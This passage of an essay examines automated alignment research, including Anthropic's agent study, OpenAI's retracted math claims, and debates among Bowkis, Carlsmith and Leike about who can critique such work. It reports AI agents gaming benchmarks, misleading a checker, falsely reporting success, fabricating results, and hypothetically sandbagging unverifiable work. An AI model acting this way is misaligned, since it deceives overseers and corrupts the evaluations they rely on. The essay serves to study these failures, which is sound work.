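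The researchers later had models read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' private reasoning, and give each a suspicion score from 1 to 5. They confirmed 39 cases of attempted cheating, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had re-run a method hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent had created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the checker about a banned plan. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method the study reported.

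The true number could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and made the final decision about suspected cheating, and a model may have the same blind spots when it checks work as when it does it. In its announcement of the study, Anthropic was "cautiously optimistic" that it had caught most of the cheating, because the model still tended to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Anthropic also acknowledged that this dependence on the model's reasoning is a reason not to rely on the method with future models.

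### What the human authors disclosed

An agent that re-runs a method and keeps the best score inflates its result through luck. The study's design did something similar on a larger scale, because it selected the best of roughly 150 automated methods for each problem. Anthropic writes in its full report that the winning score is therefore "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations".

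The bias can be large. Suppose all 150 methods are equally good and chance moves their scores by a standard deviation of four percentage points. The highest score will be about 2.65 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will look ten to eleven points better than it is. An agent that ran a single method five times and kept the best score would gain four to five points. Real methods differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller, but the report gives no estimate of its size.

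A follow-up test suggests that the final gains in leaderboard score did little to improve the model's behaviour. The researchers tested methods from different ranks on two leaderboards with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The agents had clearly found useful methods, but their highest-scoring method was not necessarily their best. Because they tested only four methods from each leaderboard, the researchers treated this as an open question.

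They also acknowledged that their comparison with people was indirect. The human researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems but could not test and revise them. On three of those seven, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had almost nothing to beat. A person who had seen a first result might have revised the idea to fix the one benchmark result that was holding the score at zero.

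Anthropic's announcement mentions that people could not revise their ideas, but its chart exaggerates how far they fell behind the agents. For deception, it compares the agents' best result, which closed 85% of the gap when averaged over several runs, with the average of six human ideas, which closed 20%. The text says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human idea closed between 62% and 71%.

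The announcement also says that Claude's fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but an appendix to the full report shows that scores on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, fell on all ten problems, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. Every method passed because the check rejected only statistically clear declines, and with 200 test prompts it could miss a drop of 11 points or more.

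Each drop is weak evidence alone, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. If a rise and a fall were equally likely each time, all ten would fall in about one of every 1,000 studies. The true odds are less extreme because several problems used the same original model, so the results were not fully independent. Still, the most likely explanation is that the safety training made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Similarly, Redwood's paper on its injury classifier included the unfavorable results, but its overall tone was too optimistic.

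Anthropic's full report contains other results that count against its approach. When the agents worked on only one prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two related ones. Three larger teams, each working on one jailbreak benchmark, had the same problem. They proposed 1,188 methods, and each team's best method made almost no difference, on average, on tests its team had not trained for.

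In a separate run, twelve agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring attempt scored 48.0, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed every check scored 21.6. The researchers had set a limit on refusals in advance, because refusing more is the easiest way to make a model look safe. Without that limit, the 48.0 attempt would have counted as the pipeline's best result, even though it made the model less helpful.

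All of these admissions came from the human authors, whose full report contains almost everything needed to criticise the study. But a reader who saw only the announcement would have missed the fall in instruction-following and the bias in the winning scores.

### Two corrections in mathematics

OpenAI's work on mathematics shows how much the source of a correction can vary, even within one company. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*). The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of these unsolved problems. According to The Decoder, Weil also claimed progress on eleven more, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

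Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, objected within days because GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published. As Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* explains, "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the model had located existing papers.

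The search was useful, but its description was wrong. Bloom could see this without access to GPT-5 because he knew what the label on his own website meant. He was not hostile to AI mathematics in general. According to Live in the Future (2026), he called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" but seven months later signed a paper supporting OpenAI's result on a different Erdős problem.

The second case began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. This time the company warned readers from the start that results without a computer-checkable proof might contain errors, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, Retraction Watch reports.

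OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, with an explanation for each, and revised 14 others, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Some revisions repaired a proof or corrected a statement, while others clarified assumptions or updated a citation. The 17 affected manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure reflects only problems noticed within the first few days.

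Nobody seems to have said publicly who found the sign error. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and withdrew papers it could not repair, which would be consistent with an outside tip. An employee or the model could also have found the error. So the case shows that OpenAI can concede an error quickly, but it doesn't establish that the company's pipeline can detect one.

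Some critics objected to OpenAI's conduct, which even a quick correction to a proof does not address. 金融界 also reports that an independent group of professional mathematicians called the mass release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Two months earlier, Howlett had reported objections to how the company handled ten other AI-generated results in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

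### Selective reporting and negative results

A pipeline can easily run hundreds of experiments, which gives it more favourable results to choose from than a human team would have. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test of whether AI research systems exploit this. The test uses five candidate results from each project's records and checks which ones the system selects. If the system keeps choosing candidates with inflated test scores, even when other evidence contradicts them, it is reporting selectively.

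Much of the evidence so far concerns cruder failures, such as made-up results and unverifiable claims of success. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a test of AI research agents, whose developers found made-up or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. It also cites two 2026 studies that point to selective reporting instead. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the successes could be verified. The gap between claimed and verified successes closed only when the system required verification before accepting a claim, so asking for honesty in the prompt is evidently not enough.

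The published literature may add its own bias. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI research systems learn from papers in which negative results are scarce, and that the bias grows as each stage's output becomes the next stage's input. The agents in Anthropic's August study began with a literature review, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed the same published approach. That approach worked, but the agents probably could not have learned from published papers which alternatives other people had tried and abandoned without publishing.

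The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did report negative results. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and eventually reported that their hypotheses had failed. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

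These negative results were weak evidence against the agents' hypotheses, because the agents had tested them on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificially generated. The original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues thought the quality was unmistakably poor. A weak negative result can also lead other researchers to give up on a good idea.

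The same agents sent their drafts for AI review dozens of times, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction, even though they had time and more than half of their budget left.

Operators can also report a pipeline's results selectively. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many machine-written papers to conferences and announce only the ones that get in. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, an early pipeline, avoided this by disclosing that they had submitted three papers to a workshop and that one had scored well enough for acceptance.

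There seems to be no published case of a pipeline reporting, without being asked, that a method it had already promoted was weaker than it had claimed. The records needed for such a report do exist. Wen and colleagues note that their agents record every failed idea and dead end by default, whereas human researchers usually publish only what worked. If the operators released these records, an outsider could count how many attempts it took to reach a winning score.

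## Who would act as critic of automated alignment research

An outsider with those records would have 1,601 attempts to examine from one study. Someone also has to make judgements that are harder than counting attempts, such as whether a benchmark measured the right thing and whether a method that works on today's models will work on more capable ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that people make such judgements badly and that nobody yet knows how to train AI agents to make them well.

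### The argument

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company that uses each generation of AI agents to help make the next one safe. Agent N and its human colleagues study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If this probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1 and puts it to work on Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either, but these agents could still produce a safety assessment that is convincing and wrong.

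1. A safety assessment depends on some tasks that have no clear test and that people judge badly.
2. Work on those tasks will contain errors that survive review, whether people or agents do it.
3. Agents' errors will be harder to catch than people's.
4. In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these. In alignment, a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

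### Tasks with no clear test

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Other tasks lack a clear test but are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell that a photograph shows a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it show one.

A company can't give a very capable AI the chance to do serious harm just to see what happens, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to interpret the results and decide how much they show about the more capable AI.

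Another is combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is not scheming but share an assumption about how such models work. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a company starts with a 20% estimate that its model is scheming, and each paper reports a test that an honest model always passes and a schemer passes half of the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten about once in 1,000 times, and the estimate falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a schemer passes every test. The estimate becomes

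0.2 × (0.9/1,024 + 0.1) / [0.2 × (0.9/1,024 + 0.1) + 0.8] ≈ 2.5%.

That is about a hundred times higher, though every test result in the ten papers is accurate.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), accepted that alignment involves tasks like these but proposed starting with others. He sorted research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields, they can see whether a number goes up. In what he called normal science, they can run experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue, which has a weak record of producing agreement.

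Much alignment research is normal science by this definition. Researchers can experiment on a language model faster than biologists can on animals, and can see far more of its internal workings than neuroscientists can of a brain's. Carlsmith would automate this kind of work first, then use a great deal of it to find better ways of judging the rest of alignment research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could use the AI to reach those results. A method of supervision that worked in this test would be more likely to work on questions whose answers nobody can check.

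Chen and colleagues took a similar approach when they used benchmarks chosen in advance to judge whether an agent's method had worked. But Carlsmith conceded that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence. He and Bowkis and colleagues disagree mostly about how much progress agents can make before that matters.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that normal science is as easy to check as he suggested. The reader had found two published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating either experiment would give the same figure. The reader thought one experiment rested on a false assumption about what it measured, and that somebody had to suspect this before anyone could test it.

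Carlsmith replied that people could test the idea once an AI had suggested it, which was all his definition required. The reader answered that people can usually check an AI's report that an idea is missing, but they can't check its report that nothing is missing. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a model as a critic, because people can trust its approval only as far as its record of finding faults justifies, and nobody has such a record on the hardest questions.

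### Whether reviewers would be fooled

Bowkis and colleagues rely mainly on history to show that errors survive review. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after the 1887 Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. For current AI, they cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The developers caught these cases, so the figures show only that models misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

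A reader of the paper objected that people already distrust AI-generated research and would discount it. A company with millions of machine-written papers, the reader argued, might give them the weight of a few thousand human ones. It would lose most of the benefit of automation, but it wouldn't become wildly overconfident. Another person replied that knowing how much to trust the work was probably a core problem, and that they had been building an interface to help. The interface listed each project's hypothesis, let people rerun the work with one click, and showed which projects shared a dataset or an assumption. So far it hadn't been good enough to replace their usual way of working.

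Distrust helps only if people apply enough of it. In the example of the ten papers, a cautious company might count only five. Its estimate would then be 0.8%, still about a third of the correct figure. The company would have discounted every paper equally, when it needed to ask what the papers had in common.

### Why agents' errors might be harder to catch

Training on human feedback teaches agents to produce work that people approve of, so when people judge badly, the errors that remain are the ones they tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Because agents share weights and training data, their errors are correlated. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and they may eventually use arguments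 that people can't follow.

Human researchers also write for approval, from reviewers and funders, and they share assumptions too. The claim is therefore that agents are worse in degree, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much worse. The Anthropic studies provide a little evidence on each side. Nobody had predicted the agents' tricks for inflating their scores, but people recognised many of them when they read the records.

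Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argued that people don't need to align a superintelligence directly, only to build an automated researcher that is as good as they are and more trustworthy. He said they would be able to understand its work because it would be in their own field.

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, had already made part of the argument in a comment to Leike. He wrote that science is trustworthy because independent groups make different mistakes and correct each other, and that a field staffed by one model would lose this. Research also requires small judgements throughout, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can check them separately.

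Leike agreed that correlated errors were a worry. He expected people to keep checking the important results for a while, which would let them notice the errors and adjust their prompts. He thought most of the small judgements didn't matter much. This answer is reasonable as long as people keep up with the checking, but the volume of research makes that harder every year.

### No time for a late correction

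When a company fails to make an AI more capable, it loses money and tries again. Bowkis and colleagues think a mistaken safety assessment could be much harder to recover from. Very little in alignment's record so far supports this directly. The faults in SAEs and causal tracing wasted researchers' time, but the models were not dangerous enough for the errors to hurt anyone.

Timing is a bigger concern, because outside critics have tended to take about a year to find faults. According to Leike, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November. If a fault in a safety assessment of Opus 4 had taken that long to find, critics would probably have published after both later models were in use.

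Leike expects progress towards an automated researcher to be continuous, so that companies can improve their safeguards a little with each model. Geoffrey Irving, another of Bowkis's co-authors, told Tom Reed (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If Leike is right, companies can learn from each assessment before the next, whereas if Irving is right, a method could pass every earlier check and fail the most important one. Leike also describes current alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce.

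### Comparing the candidates

A critic can judge a piece of research or the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect could hardly invent so much detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers usually know that a human colleague is trying to get things right, but they have less evidence of this with an AI. A critic who can see only the finished paper is therefore at a greater disadvantage when an AI produced it.

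| Critic | Independence | Access | Cost | Reason to find faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in a new conversation | Low, because its knowledge and standards are the same | Complete | Very low | Only its instructions |
| Another developer's model | Partial, because leading models share many errors | Complete, if the developer will show a rival its research | Low | Only its instructions |
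| A proof checker or hidden test | High | Only the formal statement or the final score | Low to run, often high to build | None needed |
| A trained opponent, as in debate | Low if it is a copy of the proponent | Complete | High, because of the training | Strong, because finding faults earns its reward |
| Professional human outsiders | High, unless they need the developer's goodwill | Whatever the developer shares | High | Reputation, and sometimes rivalry |
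| A public body | High from the company, lower from its government | Voluntary, unless the law requires it | High, and often slow | Public safety, subject to politics |

A proof checker is the most reliable of these critics for testing whether a proof is valid, and it would have caught the mistaken theorem about prover-estimator debate. Barnes's objection, that the method leaves her original examples unsolved, is outside its scope because it applies even if the proof is valid.

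Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and others announced in June 2026, plans to combine several of these critics. Its agents would alternate between theory and experiments, so that each can filter out false progress in the other, and its tools would let a model check its work against a model from another family. Its founders wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but acknowledged that their theorems would describe simplified systems, so experiments could still add confidence. Resolution has not yet shown that the combination works.

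A trained opponent has the best motive of the six, but it can lose to an obfuscated argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that debate usually breaks a claim into smaller claims that together prove it, whereas overlapping experiments only make a conclusion more or less likely. They think existing versions of debate have no good way of combining such evidence. Irving helped invent debate, so their paper is also a proponent's correction on this point.

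Human outsiders have had the most practice as critics. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, with one review by its own staff and another by METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measure. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts. In March 2026 METR also reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy (METR, 2026). METR thought this report mostly presented its evidence clearly but found weak reasoning in several places.

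METR's next review was more critical. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

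METR rejected the argument but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. None of the automated critics in the table could easily have given that verdict. The correction took about three months because METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR also had access to material that the public did not, which supports the earlier suggestion that well-informed outsiders make the best critics.

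But the developer controls this arrangement. Anthropic chose what to share, and one reader of the 2025 review worried that a company under more pressure might pick a lenient reviewer. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not. He thought it should request one next time.

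Outsiders from another discipline may notice a different kind of fault. In a comment on Bowkis and colleagues' paper, a reader recalled that in the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked as specified. Engineers had tested the automation against its specification, but researchers who studied human behaviour pointed out that pilots could misunderstand what it was doing.

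The UK AI Security Institute is a public body that has acted as a critic, since its staff wrote the most detailed criticism of the plan to automate alignment. Its alignment team also ran a £30 million research programme, so the institute is not purely a critic. Two of the critics on its staff, former chief scientist Irving and Pfau, have left and are now among the founders of Resolution.

Resolution, a non-profit, left government to be more independent. Its founders considered joining an AI company but wanted to stay outside, partly because "we might need to yell" if they found only obstacles. Resolution will be free to criticise the companies' research, but it will need critics too, because it will promote its own methods and need the companies' best models, which they may be unwilling to share.

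### The sparse autoencoder decision in a pipeline

If an automated pipeline had run Google DeepMind's SAE research in 2024 with the human team's target at the time, accurate reconstruction, its agents would have kept raising that score and reporting real progress on it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a measure spreads to all the research that optimises it. The DeepMind team avoided this problem by asking what SAEs were for, then testing them on a practical task.

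The table divides the team's decision into steps.

| Step | Could agents do it? | What a test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what SAEs are for | No | Whether the aim is to explain models, monitor them or explore them |
| Choose a task that SAEs ought to pass | In part | What a failure would mean, which Marks and Nanda disputed |
| Build a linear probe as a baseline | Yes | Very little |
| Think of a missing baseline | Sometimes | Whether another one is still missing |
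| Rerun the test on new data, models and SAEs | Yes | Whether the new data resemble real use |
| Compare the code and results with the text | Yes | Very little |
| Combine the evidence from four projects | In part | How much to discount for shared SAEs and shared authors |
| Decide whether the faults are fixable | In part | What an SAE that nobody has built would do |
| Decide whether to stop the research | No | What the effort is worth elsewhere |

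Agents could have done some of these steps better than the team did. A model comparing the sections of the team's post would probably have found that they are inconsistent about how many latents the probes needed. Agents could also have repeated the probing test on dozens of models in the time people took to discuss one.

The baseline that could read every token is a harder case. A competent agent could build it in minutes if someone asked for it, and the result would show whether the request was worthwhile. But an agent that didn't think of it would have reported more than twice as many wins for SAE probes, and nothing in its records would have looked wrong.

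The decision to stop is different again, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Let c be the cost of another year of research, V the value of a working method, and p the chance that the faults are fixable within the year. Continuing is worthwhile if

p × V > c.

If success would be worth ten times the cost, the team should continue when the probability of success, p, is above 10%. The DeepMind team didn't know p because it could hardly tell fundamental faults from fixable ones. Two researchers who agreed about every result would still disagree about whether to continue if one put p at 5% and the other at 20%. The surest way to find out would be to do the extra year of research, but that would incur the cost the team was deciding whether to accept.

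V depends on what the team wants and what else it could be doing. Bowkis and colleagues list such choices about how to divide resources between research directions as another important task that people supervise badly.

Automation makes researchers less likely to abandon a method. If agents cut the cost of an attempt to a tenth, the chance of success needed to justify one falls from 10% to 1%, and almost any method is worth another try. Leike suggests something like this, letting models try many ideas and filtering the results afterwards. The time people spend filtering then becomes the main expense, and counting only the computing bill leaves it out.

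### Which role machines can fill

Leike gives machines the largest role. He thinks they can do most of the research and much of the checking, while people read the results that matter. This assumes that research is easier to judge than to produce. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike compared this to sport, where spectators can tell who is winning even if they can't play, though he allowed for exceptions. He also assumes that taste is a small part of the work, and suggests that models could repeat the most interesting experiments many times to gain confidence in them. Repetition would expose a lucky result or a bug. It wouldn't have helped with the two figures for chemical messengers, because each experiment gave the same answer every time.

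The weakest part of Leike's case is the supervision of hard tasks that have no clear test. Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve it, and Leike acknowledged that the company had not made much progress.

Carlsmith would let machines fill both roles in experimental research, and in other research once they had proved themselves. He assumes that supervision methods that work on checkable questions will also work on uncheckable ones. He also sets scheming aside for much of the argument, but a scheming agent could do excellent work where people could check it and deliberately do worse work elsewhere, so its good record would be misleading. He adds that the plan needs time and money that companies may not spend.

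Bowkis and colleagues would not yet rely on machines either to do alignment research or to criticise it when the work has no clear test. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that people can't make up for their own poor judgement by being more suspicious or reviewing more carefully. Resolution's founders share these doubts but think automation is worth attempting, with experienced researchers choosing the directions. They assume that proofs about simplified systems will be a useful guide to real ones, and say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

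Part of this disagreement is about things researchers could measure. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. They also suggest using finished research that is too recent for the agents to have seen, so that the right answer is known. If the second team found nearly every error, Leike's plan would look much safer. However, the planted errors would include only those that somebody knew how to make. A physicist planting errors in 1880 would not have included the aether, because physicists then generally believed it existed.
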